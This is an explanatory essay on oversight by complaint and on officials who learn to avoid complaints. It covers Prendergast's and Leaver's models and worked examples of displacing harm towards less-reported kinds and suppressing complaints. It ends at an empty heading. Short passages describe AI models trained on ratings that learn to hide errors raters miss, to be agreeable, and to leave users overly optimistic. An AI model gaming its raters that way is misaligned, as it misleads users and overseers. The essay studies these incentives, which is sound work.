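# Strategic Agents That Learn to Avoid Triggering Complaints

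## Oversight by complaint, and agents who anticipate it

Under oversight by complaint, the party responsible for some work looks into it only when someone affected by it objects. Governments oversee much of their administration this way, and companies much of their customer service. Developers of AI systems do something similar when they train models on user ratings. This kind of oversight takes few resources and directs attention to problems that someone cares about. Its weakness is that the overseer sees only the complaints, so an agent can reduce them without reducing the harm it causes.

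Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of delegation. The principal is the party that delegates a decision, and the agent is the party that makes it on the principal's behalf. In a benefits office, for example, a ministry writes the rules for a disability allowance and a caseworker decides who meets them. The ministry delegates because it cannot read every file, so it sees the caseworker's decisions but not how carefully the caseworker read the files. Economists call this hidden action. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, gives three conditions under which delegation goes badly for the principal: the agent can act without asking first, the two want different things, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. In the benefits office, the caseworker always acts without asking, since that is the point of delegating. Their interests differ whenever the caseworker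 would rather finish the files quickly than get each one right. Complaints are supposed to give the ministry a check on the caseworker's decisions.

Claimants are more likely to report some errors than others. A caseworker can refuse someone who qualifies or pay someone who doesn't. The refused claimant may well write to the ministry, while the one wrongly paid has good reason to keep quiet. The economists Canice Prendergast and Clare Leaver built formal models of official behaviour based on this asymmetry.

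### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard vocabulary comes from research on the US Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the principal inspects a sample of the agent's work whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, the principal acts when an affected party complains. Congress did little patrolling, they argued, because it preferred fire-alarm oversight, as a sensible legislator would. This was their answer to the common charge that Congress had handed power to federal agencies and then stopped watching them.

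The reasons, as McCubbins later restated them, mostly concern the legislator's time and credit. A patrol spends hours reviewing work that turns out to be fine. A complaint comes from a constituent who cares, so fixing the problem earns gratitude, whereas a problem that a patrol finds may not matter to any voter. McCubbins also thinks alarms secure better compliance, because the rewards and sanctions that follow them have a definite target. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 helps outsiders raise alarms by requiring agencies to give notice of what they are considering, take comments from interested parties and deal explicitly with the evidence. An outsider can spot trouble at any of these points and call a member of Congress.

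All of this explains why alarms suit legislators, but not whether alarms find most of the harm. McCubbins acknowledges that participation is lopsided, but says this does not hurt members of Congress politically, because diffuse groups that fail to take part are also unlikely to become an electoral force. This filter helps legislators see which problems will lose them votes, but it also makes the number of complaints a biased measure of harm from the start.

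### From harm to complaint

Four things have to happen, in order, before a harm becomes an effective complaint.

1. The victim notices it. A claimant who receives a refusal letter notices. A claimant whose allowance is slightly too low, because the caseworker skipped a form, may never find out.
2. The victim traces it to the agent. This gets harder as time passes and as more people handle the case. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, describes the difference that organisation makes: an organised interest already has the expertise to work out what an agency's proposal will do, while an unorganised one must first invest in learning.
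3. The victim can afford to speak. Complaining takes time and sometimes money, and a claimant who depends on the same caseworker next year may think it unwise.
4. Someone with power over the agent listens and acts. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know a good deal about the procedures for controlling agencies and far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene.

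Complaints may not correct an agency even when politicians listen to them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, show that an agency can sometimes depart openly from the law's intent. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President struck a compromise, and the agency then shifts the policy towards what one of the three wanted all along. That one will block any correction, so even an accurate complaint that everyone hears can change nothing. An agency that foresees this has little to fear from complaints.

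If each of the four steps succeeds four times in five, given that the previous one did, about 41 per cent of harms (0.8⁴) end in an effective complaint. Complaints could still serve as a rough index of harm if this rate were the same for every victim, but it varies. It is zero for a voiceless party, meaning someone harmed who cannot complain to the overseer, such as an absent third person or a future resident. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, study how uneven information from the media, interest groups and constituents leads to uneven political control.

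The agent can also influence each step. A caseworker can word the letter vaguely or mention the appeals form on the letter's last page.

### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

Complaints can also be false. Bawn notes that the people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, and they may exaggerate or lie. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) worked out when a principal can still learn from their complaints.

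In their model, a policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The agent proposes a new policy, and the principal knows the position of the existing policy but not of the proposal. An informant who knows the proposal's position tells the principal that it is better or worse for her than the existing policy. A third party then reveals the truth with probability *v*. If this exposes a lie, the informant pays a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*. The principal can also pay to inspect the proposal herself before she accepts or rejects it.

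Four things help the overseer learn from an alarm: a penalty for lying, a visible sacrifice that an informed party chose to make, an informant who wants what she wants, and some chance of verification. Except in extreme cases, none is necessary or sufficient on its own. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from the alarm, and if inspection is also too expensive, delegating power amounts to giving it away.

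A penalty for lying does not make the informant honest, but it lets the principal rule out lies that would gain the informant too little. Suppose the principal's ideal policy is 0.2, the existing policy is 0.6, and the expected penalty for a lie is 0.1. The informant says that a proposal is better for her than the existing policy. If the proposal were actually at 0.65, slightly worse for her, the lie could move policy by only 0.05, which is less than the penalty. She can therefore rule out any proposal between 0.6 and 0.7. She cannot rule out one at 0.9, because a lie that moved policy by 0.3 might have been worth the penalty.

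Lupia and McCubbins advise setting informants against each other, since informants have good reason not to lie when an adversary would enjoy exposing them. This works best on issues where many informed parties have a stake. It suits a benefits office poorly because the refused claimant has a stake and information, but hardly anyone on the other side has both.

The model is also limited because its informant must always send one of the two messages and cannot stay silent. It is a theory of how to treat complaints once they are made, but most of the difficulty with complaint-based oversight comes from problems that no one reports.

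### What silence can mean

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, let informants withhold what they know. They model an election in which voters are the principal and the incumbent is the agent, with three kinds of informant. A neutral informant passes on whatever it knows, a challenger for the office passes on only what hurts the incumbent, and an interested party wants a particular policy whatever the facts are. Silence can then mean either that the informant had nothing to report or that it suppressed something, and which is more likely depends on the informant. An association of civil engineers will always announce that the nation's bridges are failing, so its silence would be good news. Silence from a group that has just got the policy it wanted is much less reassuring, because the group would also withhold evidence that the policy had failed.

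Officials can see all this coming. In the model the incumbent either acts or leaves things alone, and a less able incumbent has a hunch about which is right that is correct with probability *q*, somewhere above one half. Evidence of a mistake reaches the challenger with probability π₁ if she acted and π₀ if she left things alone. Say her hunch is to act. If she follows it, the chance of exposure is (1 − *q*)π₁. If she goes against it, the chance is *q*π₀. She therefore does what she believes is wrong whenever

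π₁/π₀ > *q*/(1 − *q*).

If her hunch that she should act is right 70 per cent of the time, and mistaken action comes to light 60 per cent of the time but mistaken inaction only 20 per cent, then acting carries an 18 per cent risk of exposure and doing nothing carries a 14 per cent risk. She does nothing because the risk of exposure is lower, even though she is then wrong 70 per cent of the time instead of 30.

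The distortion occurs only if voters can check the informant's evidence. If they can't, they ignore a biased informant, and the incumbent has no reason to fear him. Cameron and Gordon find the overall effect of alarms on voters ambiguous, because checkable alarms also help voters tell able officials from less able ones. If incumbents can publicise their own successes, the distortion disappears when the informant is a challenger, but it can survive when he is an interested party.

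The ministry cannot tell from an empty complaints inbox which of at least three things is happening in the benefits office. The caseworkers may expect complaints about bad decisions and so make good ones, which is how the system is meant to work. They may be practising displacement, which means replacing a harm likely to be reported with one less likely to be reported, for instance by approving doubtful claims. Or they may be practising alarm suppression, which means making a harm less likely to be reported without reducing it, as with the appeals form on the last page.

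The classic argument for the charitable reading comes from Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* and at greater length in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). They argued that effective congressional control of regulatory agencies would itself make hearings rare. If an agency knows that Congress can cut its budget or investigate it publicly, it behaves, and Congress seldom has to do either. They were replying to critics of Congress who had inferred from the rarity of hearings that the agencies ran themselves.

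Both theories predict quiet, so the researchers looked for evidence elsewhere, in the caseload of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. They measured the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. Those ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the new Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share under older statutes such as those on fur, wool and textile labelling, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher. The clash of 1979, when Congress denounced the FTC as out of control, followed an almost complete change of the subcommittee's membership after the 1976 election. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. On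 this account, the FTC had been obeying the subcommittee's previous members.

This is good evidence, at least for one agency, that quiet can coexist with control, although a shift in the national mood could have moved senators and regulators together. It is much weaker evidence that quiet means little harm, because the FTC's caseload followed the wishes of a subcommittee, and Weingast and Moran themselves warn that such committees may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole. Their method may be the more lasting contribution, since they could tell the two theories apart only by examining the agency's work directly. Ban and Hill report in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* that the broader debate over how much influence oversight gives Congress continues.

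### Three ways of coming to avoid complaints

An agent can end up avoiding complaints in three ways, only one of which requires a plan. The word "anticipate" suggests calculation, but calculation is only sometimes involved.

With foresight, the caseworker works out that a refusal will bring a letter to the ministry and an approval won't, and decides accordingly. She can also learn from experience, without predicting complaints. Her refusals have led to unpleasant meetings and her approvals haven't, so over a few years she refuses less. Selection works without any individual changing. The office promotes caseworkers with clean records and lets the others go, and after enough turnover it consists of people whose habits generate few complaints, some because they are careful and some because they are lenient or hard to reach.

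An agent with foresight can change its behaviour on the day the ministry announces a new complaints procedure. Experience changes behaviour only after some complaints have come in, and selection only as staff come and go. An investigator who finds no scheme to hide harm has ruled out deliberate concealment, but the harm may still be hidden, because experience or selection can lead agents to hide it without intending to.

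All three lead to the effect known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Complaints may track harm reasonably well until people's careers depend on them. After that, people are rewarded for anything that lowers the number of complaints, and reducing harm is only one way to do that, often the most laborious.

Training an AI model on ratings is closest to selection, with elements of experience. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a request into text. Developers have the model write several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. Ordinary users may also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers commonly train a second model to predict their ratings. Its prediction serves as the reward, the score that reinforcement learning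 trains the language model to raise. The training program generates answers, scores them, and adjusts the numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, then repeats this many times. This works whether or not the model has any notion of a rater or wish to please one. Raters can mark down only the faults they notice, so an answer with an error they miss scores as well as a correct one, and scores better if they find it more agreeable.

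## Formal models of officials who fear complaints

Economists described officials who avoid complaints decades before they modelled them. The early cases came from American utility regulation, in which state commissions set the prices that private electricity companies may charge. In 1972 George Hilton argued that commissioners could not count on reappointment because their terms did not coincide with those of state governors. In his account, commissioners kept the regulated companies content because they would soon need another job and the companies could offer one. Hilton called this "minimal squawk" behaviour. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) adopted the phrase for decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes out of public view.

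Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, saw the same commissions as passive, waiting for pressure and then adapting to it. Companies would ask for a price review when their costs were rising but had no reason to when costs were falling, so he expected almost no formal reviews in those years. Joskow (1975), in *Regulatory Activities by Government Agencies*, reported a similar finding by Stephen Breyer and Paul MacAvoy that the Federal Power Commission, which regulated natural-gas pipelines, acted mainly as an arbiter. When it had to limit the companies' profits, it chose its figures as inoffensively as it could, by referring to estimates made elsewhere.

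Joskow's accounts do not depend on anyone taking a bribe. But they leave open how much an official will concede to avoid complaints and what her superiors should do about it, and answering those questions requires a formal model.

### The claimant, the caseworker and the ministry

The best-known model is in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003). It has an official, a client and a principal, who correspond well to the caseworker, the claimant and the ministry in the benefits office. A claimant is equally likely to qualify for the allowance or not. A correct decision is worth 1 to society, and wrongly granting or wrongly denying the allowance is worth 0.

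Events run in this order.

1. The ministry announces a salary, a penalty for any caseworker it finds to be wrong, and how often it will investigate each kind of case. It cannot go back on these later.
2. The caseworker chooses whether to study the file carefully. Care costs her effort, and the ministry cannot see it.
3. She forms a view of whether the claimant qualifies, which is right with probability *q*. Careful study raises *q*. The claimant knows the truth for certain.
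4. She approves or refuses the claim.
5. The claimant complains or stays silent.
6. The ministry investigates with the probability it announced. An investigation always finds the truth. If the caseworker was wrong, the ministry reverses her decision and imposes the penalty.

The claimant wants the allowance whether or not he qualifies. If the official approves it, he doesn't complain, even if he knows the approval was a mistake. If she rightly refuses it, he also stays silent, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation would only confirm the refusal. Only claimants who are wrongly refused complain, and in the model all of them do.

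A complaint proves that the caseworker made a mistake. If a refused claimant doesn't complain, the ministry can conclude that the refusal was correct, but it learns nothing when an approved claimant stays silent. All of this depends on complaining being a slight burden. If it were no burden, every refused claimant might as well complain, and if it were a very heavy one, nobody would.

### When capitulation is the safer choice

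If the caseworker reads a file and thinks the claimant does not qualify, she can refuse him or capitulate. Capitulating means giving a client what he wants, against her own judgment, to avoid a complaint.

Write *r*(0,c) for the chance that the ministry investigates a refusal after a complaint, and *r*(1,n) for the chance that it investigates an approval that nobody complained about. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The claimant then complains, and the ministry investigates with probability *r*(0,c). If she approves, she is wrong with probability *q*, since her own evidence points the other way. Nobody complains, and the ministry investigates with probability *r*(1,n). She therefore refuses honestly only if

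(1 − *q*)·*r*(0,c) ≤ *q*·*r*(1,n).

Prendergast calls this condition innocuous and derives most of his results from it. The penalty for mistakes multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels, so doubling the penalty does not make the official more honest once she has read the file. Only her accuracy and the two investigation rates matter.

Suppose a ministry ignores the caseworker's incentives and investigates only when the expected benefit justifies the cost. In Prendergast's main numerical case, investigating with probability *r* costs *r*²/2. The marginal cost is therefore *r*, so the ministry should raise *r* until it equals the chance that an investigation will find a mistake. After a complaint that chance is 1, so the ministry investigates every complaint. If an honest caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time, one approval in five is wrong, so the ministry investigates 20 per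 cent of approvals. It never investigates a refusal that drew no complaint.

If the official is 80 per cent sure that a claim should fail (*q* = 0.8), her expected penalty is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 of the full penalty for an honest refusal and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an approval, so she approves the claim. Approving makes her four times as likely to be wrong, but a wrong approval is only a fifth as likely as a wrong refusal to lead to an investigation.

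Greater accuracy would not change her mind. With these costs she compares 1 − *q* with *q*(1 − *q*), and the first is larger for any *q* below 1. If the ministry kept to these rates, she would approve everyone and have no reason to read the files. Complaints would fall from 10 per cent of cases to none, but wrong decisions would rise from 20 per cent to 50. This is the simplest form of displacement, in which all the wrong refusals disappear and a larger number of wrong approvals replace them.

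The result depends on what investigations cost, and capitulation is a problem where quiet approvals are hard to check. Suppose instead that investigating with probability *r* costs *r*³/3, so that a modest amount of checking is very cheap. The ministry would then check about 45 per cent of approvals (the square root of 0.2) for its own reasons. The caseworker's expected penalty for capitulating would be 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 of the full penalty, and she would refuse honestly without any special arrangement.

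Prendergast makes the same point with examples from two private businesses. A car dealer who hands over a Mercedes to a customer who paid for a Toyota will be found out at the next stock count. A cinema employee who lets a fifteen-year-old into an adult film probably won't be, because the till records the ticket sale but not the customer's age.

### What the ministry can do

The ministry has to make refusing safer relative to approving. It can do this by investigating fewer complaints, checking more of the approvals that nobody complained about, or both. But ignoring a complaint leaves a known mistake uncorrected, and each extra check on approvals costs more than it is likely to recover.

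To find the best mix for *q* = 0.8, write *x* for the share of complaints investigated and *y* for the share of quiet approvals. Wrong refusals are a tenth of all cases. Approvals are half of all cases, and a fifth of them are wrong. The net value of investigating is then

0.1(*x* − *x*²/2) + 0.5(0.2*y* − *y*²/2).

Honesty requires 0.2*x* ≤ 0.8*y*. The ministry distorts its investigations no more than it must, so it sets *y* = *x*/4. Putting this into the formula leaves

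0.125*x* − 0.065625*x*²,

which is largest at *x* = 0.125/0.13125, or about 0.952. That makes *y* about 0.238. The ministry investigates about 95 per cent of complaints and 24 per cent of quiet approvals, and refusing and capitulating now both cost the caseworker 0.19 of the penalty.

For any accuracy, the two rates are *x* = *q*/(1 − *q* + *q*²) and *y* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q* + *q*²).

| Caseworker's accuracy | Complaints investigated | Quiet approvals investigated | Quiet approvals worth investigating if she were honest anyway |
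|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | 53% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 11% | 10% |

The ministry ignores more of the justified complaints about a caseworker when she is less accurate, because an unsure caseworker has more to fear from a complaint and needs more protection before she will refuse anyone. When accuracy is very low, the ministry does better to drop the penalty and stop trying to get careful work. The caseworker then has no reason to be careful, but also no reason to give in to applicants. If a careless caseworker is no better than a coin toss and care takes almost no effort, the ministry should try to get careful work only when care raises accuracy above about 0.53.

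At 95 and 24 per cent, a caseworker expects the same penalty whether she reads each file carefully and decides honestly or approves everybody unread. Careful, honest work gives an expected 0.1 × 0.952 + 0.1 × 0.238 = 0.119 of the penalty per case. Approving everybody gives 0.5 × 0.238, which is also 0.119, and saves her the reading. Prendergast treats honesty and effort as separate conditions, and his numerical example assumes that effort is almost no burden, so the problem is barely visible there. A real ministry would have to check slightly more approvals than the formula gives and set a penalty heavy enough for the small difference to outweigh the effort. The size of the penalty therefore affects whether she opens the file, even though it cancels out of her decision once she has read it.

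The ministry would also find it hard to keep its promise to ignore some complaints. Every complaint in the model is justified, so once one arrives, the ministry would rather investigate it. Prendergast assumes that the ministry can bind itself in advance, which seems optimistic for a public body whose minister answers questions about individual cases.

Several familiar grievances about bureaucracy follow from the remedy, including that officials are checked a lot but the checks catch little. In the worked example, the ministry investigates 21.4 per cent of all cases instead of 20 per cent, yet corrects 59.5 per cent of mistakes instead of 60 per cent. These differences are tiny, but the effect is clearer at an accuracy of 0.55, where the share of mistakes corrected falls from 72.5 to 66.4 per cent.

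Oversight is also biased against claimants, but only relative to the investigations that would be efficient if caseworkers were honest anyway. The ministry overlooks some wrong refusals and catches more wrong approvals, and both reduce the number of claimants who get the allowance. With *q* = 0.8, 57.1 per cent get it, against 58 per cent under the efficient investigations. Only 50 per cent qualify, so claimants as a group still get more than correct decisions would give them.

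The ministry can also use delay, because a caseworker who keeps a file longer learns more and has less reason to fear a complaint. At the 95 and 24 per cent rates, a caseworker with an accuracy of 0.8 is indifferent between refusing and capitulating. If a few more weeks raised her accuracy to 0.9, her expected penalty would be about 0.10 of the full penalty for an honest refusal and 0.21 for capitulating. The ministry therefore makes her wait longer than the better information alone would justify. Claimants wait a long time for simple decisions, partly because the delay makes caseworkers more willing to refuse claims.

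### Why officials decide the cases where complaints mislead

Complaints work well in a shop because a customer who receives the wrong size, whether too large or too small, wants the right one and says so. Prendergast shows that honesty is not a problem with clients like this, since a false decision is more likely to bring a complaint than a true one. The principal investigates every decision that draws a complaint and no others.

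A client who wants the right outcome, and knows better than the official what it is, can choose for himself, so the official adds nothing. Officials are useful when clients would choose badly from society's point of view. A claimant would always award himself the allowance, and a lazy student would give himself an A. These clients will never report a mistake in their own favour, so the conflict of interest that makes officials necessary also makes complaints an unreliable check on them.

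Prendergast concludes from this that the bureaucracies we observe are always inefficient, meaning that they do worse than they would if their clients reported every mistake. But no arrangement in his model does better for the clients they actually have, so he warns against comparing the police with a department store.

Prices can sometimes correct clients' incentives. A patient who pays part of the cost of a test is less likely to ask for one he doesn't need. But insurance is supposed to spare him that cost, and if the charge would have to be large, having an official ration tests may be less bad. Selling grades would be worse, because a student who can buy an A has less reason to study.

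An official also shouldn't decide every case in which clients can't be trusted. The model treats wrong refusals and wrong approvals as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Anyone who dials 911, the American emergency number, can expect the police or fire brigade to turn up, because ignoring a real call does much more harm than responding to a false one.

An earlier article, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast 2002), went further and found that when clients and the principal want different things, client feedback can reduce welfare, and the principal may benefit from limiting clients' ability to complain. It also supports the later model's unargued assumption that officials want to avoid investigation. In the earlier model, an official's pay depends on how able she appears. An investigation could in principle help her, but on average it hurts her because clients point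 out only mistakes.

### Leaver's official, who fears for her reputation

Leaver assumes different motives. The official wants to make the right decision, and also wants an outside audience of future employers or professional peers to think her able. Leaver cites interviews in which managers in Britain's National Health Service described both a sense of vocation and a wish to protect their professional reputation.

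The example is a commissioner who regulates an electricity company. The company's unavoidable costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The commissioner can be tough and open a review to cut the company's prices, which is right when costs are low, or she can be generous and leave prices alone, which is right when costs are high. She has some evidence about costs, and this evidence is right more often if she is more able. Only the commissioner knows how able she is.

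The company moves first by announcing which of the official's decisions it will publicise. It can then reveal its true costs or say nothing. Leaver shows that, when reputation matters enough, the company's best policy is to expose the quality of tough decisions and stay silent about generous ones.

A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose that able commissioners read costs correctly 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent, that the two types are equally common, and that every commissioner follows her evidence. After a generous decision, the audience's estimate of the chance that she is able stays at 50 per cent. After a tough decision, the estimate rises to 60 per cent (0.9/1.5) if the company shows that the decision was right, and falls to 20 per cent (0.1/0.5) if the company shows that it was wrong.

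An able commissioner who is tough can expect a reputation of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 per cent, so she welcomes the scrutiny. A less able one can expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent, so being tough lowers her reputation by six points on average, even when her evidence supports it.

Her public spirit, however, gives her a reason to be tough when her evidence points to low costs, because being tough is then right 60 per cent of the time and being generous 40 per cent. With these numbers, she starts to be generous despite that evidence once having a perfect reputation instead of a hopeless one is worth more to her than 3.3 right decisions (0.20/0.06).

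Even then, a less able commissioner is not always generous. If less able commissioners were never tough, toughness would prove that a commissioner was able, and the less able would want to be tough after all. Leaver finds that they follow their evidence some of the time and are generous regardless of it the rest of the time. The more they care about reputation, the more often they are generous, up to a limit. If able commissioners are accurate 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent, a less able commissioner ignores evidence for toughness at most about 13 per cent of the time.

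The bias arises because the publicity is one-sided. Both kinds of commissioner would follow their evidence if the company revealed nothing, because the audience would learn nothing about the quality of their decisions. They would also follow it if the company revealed everything, because generous mistakes would come out too and a less able commissioner could not conceal that she was less able. Exposing only the generous decisions would bias her towards toughness, the opposite of what the company wants.

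An outsider could easily mistake this leniency for corruption, since the regulator goes easy on the company and the company profits. The economist George Stigler explained such leniency as capture, in which regulators sell favourable policies to the industry they oversee. The usual precaution against capture is to keep terms short, so that regulators and companies have less time to build a corrupt relationship. But in Leaver's model short terms make the leniency worse, because a commissioner with two years left will soon be looking for work and has little time to enjoy having decided well. Leaver tested this prediction on records of American electricity regulators. She recommends longer terms, though she does not go as far as recommending jobs for life. She also suggests appointing fewer mid-career professionals to short posts, and holding independent audits that publicise good decisions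 as well as mistakes.

### Where the two models part

In Prendergast's model the official fears a penalty from her own superiors, while in Leaver's she fears the opinion of potential future employers, who may never have any power over her. In the first case, a principal such as a ministry can make capitulation less attractive directly, because it sets its own investigation rates. In the second, it cannot control what future employers think of a commissioner, but it can make sure they see her generous decisions as well as her tough ones.

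The complainants also differ. Prendergast's claimant has one case and complains after the decision if it was wrong and went against him. Leaver's company plans ahead and uses the threat of publicity to change the decision. The company may rarely have to publicize mistakes, because the commissioner most likely to make them sometimes treats it generously to avoid criticism. In her model, a lack of public criticism can therefore mean that the threat is working.

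The two models also differ on who gives in. In the quadratic case of Prendergast's model, every caseworker would give in under efficient investigation, however accurate she is. In Leaver's model, only the less able do, and only some of the time. If Leaver is right, an agency can reduce the bias by hiring better people. Hiring better people also helps in Prendergast's model, but mainly because the ministry then has less need to distort its investigations.

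Prendergast's and Leaver's models both imply that the principal should examine decisions that nobody complained about. Prendergast's caseworker stays honest because the principal reviews approvals that drew no complaint, and Leaver recommends audits. Both are forms of police-patrol oversight. In these models, inspecting sound work is useful because the chance of inspection changes what officials decide beforehand.

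### What happens if the assumptions fail

In Prendergast's model, claimants know whether they qualify and always complain when wrongly refused. Real claimants often don't notice a mistake or can't afford to fight it. Suppose that only 41 per cent of the wrongly refused complain, as would happen if four hurdles each stopped one in five of those remaining. Prendergast does not work through this case, but his quadratic costs imply that the ministry still investigates every complaint and 20 per cent of approvals. It now also investigates 13 per cent of refusals that draw no complaint, because that is the share of them that are wrong. The caseworker loses about 0.10 of the penalty by refusing honestly and still loses 0.16 by capitulating, so she refuses honestly.

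The caseworker no longer capitulates, but that is because most of the people she wrongs don't complain, and about half of the wrong refusals now stand. Capitulation is a problem in complaint systems that work well, but where complaining is hard, the larger problem is wrongly refused claimants who stay silent. If the caseworker can tell which claimants are likely to complain, both problems can occur at once, because she can approve their doubtful claims and refuse everyone else's.

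Neither model includes false complaints. Prendergast rules them out by making investigations infallible, so a rightly refused claimant has nothing to gain by complaining. Leaver's company can stay silent but cannot lie. In Prendergast's model, the caseworker would have no reason to capitulate if every refused claimant complained. A complaint would then carry no information, and the ministry would have reason to investigate only 20 per cent of refusals, the same share as approvals. The caseworker's expected penalty would be 0.04 of the full penalty for an honest refusal and 0.16 for capitulating.

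It works only if the investigators are never wrong and the ministry is willing to set most complaints aside. Suppose instead that the ministry investigates every complaint, and that investigators wrongly side with the claimant in one out of every twenty sound refusals. The official's expected loss from an honest refusal rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, which gives her more reason to give in than she had at the start. False complaints therefore do the most harm when the overseer investigates them all and sometimes gets them wrong, which is probably the more realistic case.

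The most important assumption in Prendergast's model is that only the claimant can complain, even though a wrong approval always harms someone, if only the taxpayer. Prendergast says this is unrealistic in some settings. For example, a crime victim can object when the police let a suspect go. He thinks the model fits best where the people harmed don't know about the mistake or are too scattered to object, as with an unnecessary medical procedure.

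A little opposition is enough to change the result. Suppose that someone reports one wrong approval in ten, and that the ministry investigates every such report along with 18 per cent of the approvals that nobody reports. The caseworker's expected penalty for capitulating is then 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18), or about 0.21 of the full penalty, while for an honest refusal it is still 0.20, so she refuses. The ministry no longer needs to ignore justified complaints or over-check approvals.

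These numbers are for the quadratic case with an accuracy of 0.8, and a different cost of investigation would move the threshold. But the same thing should happen in any setting where a complaint about a generous mistake is as likely to bring an investigation as a complaint about a harsh one. Leaver expects minimal squawk behaviour to weaken as more informed groups take an interest. She doubts that consumer and environmental groups will organise well enough without help, and proposes subsidising user forums so that customers can expose generous mistakes. A subsidy can help customers who would complain if they knew more or were better organised, but not people who cannot complain, such as future residents. Their interests depend on whether the principal checks the decisions that drew no complaint.

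## Why fewer complaints can mean more harm

Prendergast's caseworker can make only two kinds of mistake, and one of them never brings a complaint. Most agents can do harm in many ways, and victims report some kinds more often than others. If *h* is the amount of each kind of harm and *p* is the chance that someone reports it, the overseer should expect

complaints = *h*₁*p*₁ + *h*₂*p*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*p*ₙ.

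Total harm is *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ if one unit of each kind is equally bad. An agent that wants fewer complaints can reduce the harm, shift it towards kinds with a lower *p*, or suppress complaints by lowering a *p*.

### Three ways to get from 55 complaints to 23

In an invented example, a benefits office makes two kinds of mistake. In harm A, a monthly payment fails to arrive, and half the victims complain. In harm B, the office miscalculates an allowance, and the claimant loses the same sum in small amounts over a year. Only one in twenty victims of B complains. With 100 cases of each, the office can expect 50 + 5 = 55 complaints.

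The manager now moves staff from calculating allowances to following up on payments. Missed payments fall to 20 and miscalculations rise to 260. Complaints drop to 23, with 10 about missed payments and 13 about miscalculations, while total harm rises from 200 to 280. The office could have reached 23 complaints in other ways.

| What the office does | Cases of A | Cases of B | Complaints | Total harm |
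|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 55 | 200 |
| Prevents 64 missed payments | 36 | 100 | 23 | 136 |
| Makes missed payments harder to report, so that 18% of victims complain | 100 | 100 | 23 | 200 |
| Moves staff from calculations to payments | 20 | 260 | 23 | 280 |

Avoiding one missed payment (A) prevents 0.5 complaints on average, and each extra miscalculation (B) adds 0.05. Replacing one A with *k* Bs therefore reduces complaints if 0.05*k* is less than 0.5, which means *k* must be below 10. In general, *k* must be below *p*(A)/*p*(B). Harm increases whenever *k* is above 1, so any *k* between 1 and 10 reduces complaints while increasing harm.

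The lower limit on *k* depends on how severe each harm is. If a missed payment does three times as much damage as a miscalculation, a swap adds to harm only when *k* is above 3. If it does ten times as much, every swap that cuts complaints also cuts harm. Complaints are therefore a fair guide to harm if people report harms in proportion to how bad they are.

Whether the office displaces harm or prevents it also depends on how much work each takes. Preventing a missed payment avoids 0.5 complaints, and replacing it with two miscalculations avoids 0.4. An office that cares only about complaints will prefer the replacement if it takes less than four-fifths as much effort as prevention.

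Suppressing complaints can take even less effort, because one rewritten letter affects every victim at once. It also leaves less reason to prevent harm afterwards. Once only 18 per cent of victims complain, preventing a missed payment avoids 0.18 complaints on average, instead of 0.5.

An overseer who knows only that reporting chances lie between 5 and 50 per cent can infer little from the total number of complaints. Leaving random variation aside, 55 complaints could come from 110 to 1,100 harms, and 23 complaints from 46 to 460. She can be sure that harm has fallen only if complaints drop from 55 to below 5.5, a more than tenfold fall, because the highest possible reporting chance is ten times the lowest.

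### Delayed harm and voiceless parties

An agent can also lower the reporting chance by postponing a harm until after her appraisal. Suppose half the victims of some harm eventually complain, but only a tenth of the harm comes to light in the two years before the agent changes jobs. The chance that counts for her is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as for a miscalculation. The victims are just as willing to complain, but her successor will receive most of the complaints, so she can replace one immediate harm with up to nine postponed ones and still look better.

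In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in AI models that give advice. A user who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation doesn't yet know how the purchase will turn out, so her rating depends on expectations that the assistant has just shaped. Training on such ratings therefore favours answers that leave users too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose asking for the rating after the user has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to make users too optimistic, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user. This method helps when the advice harms the user after the conversation, but not when it harms someone else.

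For a voiceless party, *p* is zero and *k* has no upper limit. The office could replace a single missed payment with any amount of harm to future residents, and complaints would still fall. If some harms have no chance of being reported, the overseer can infer from 55 complaints that there were at least 110 harms, but she can no longer put an upper limit on the number.

### Effort moves to the measured task

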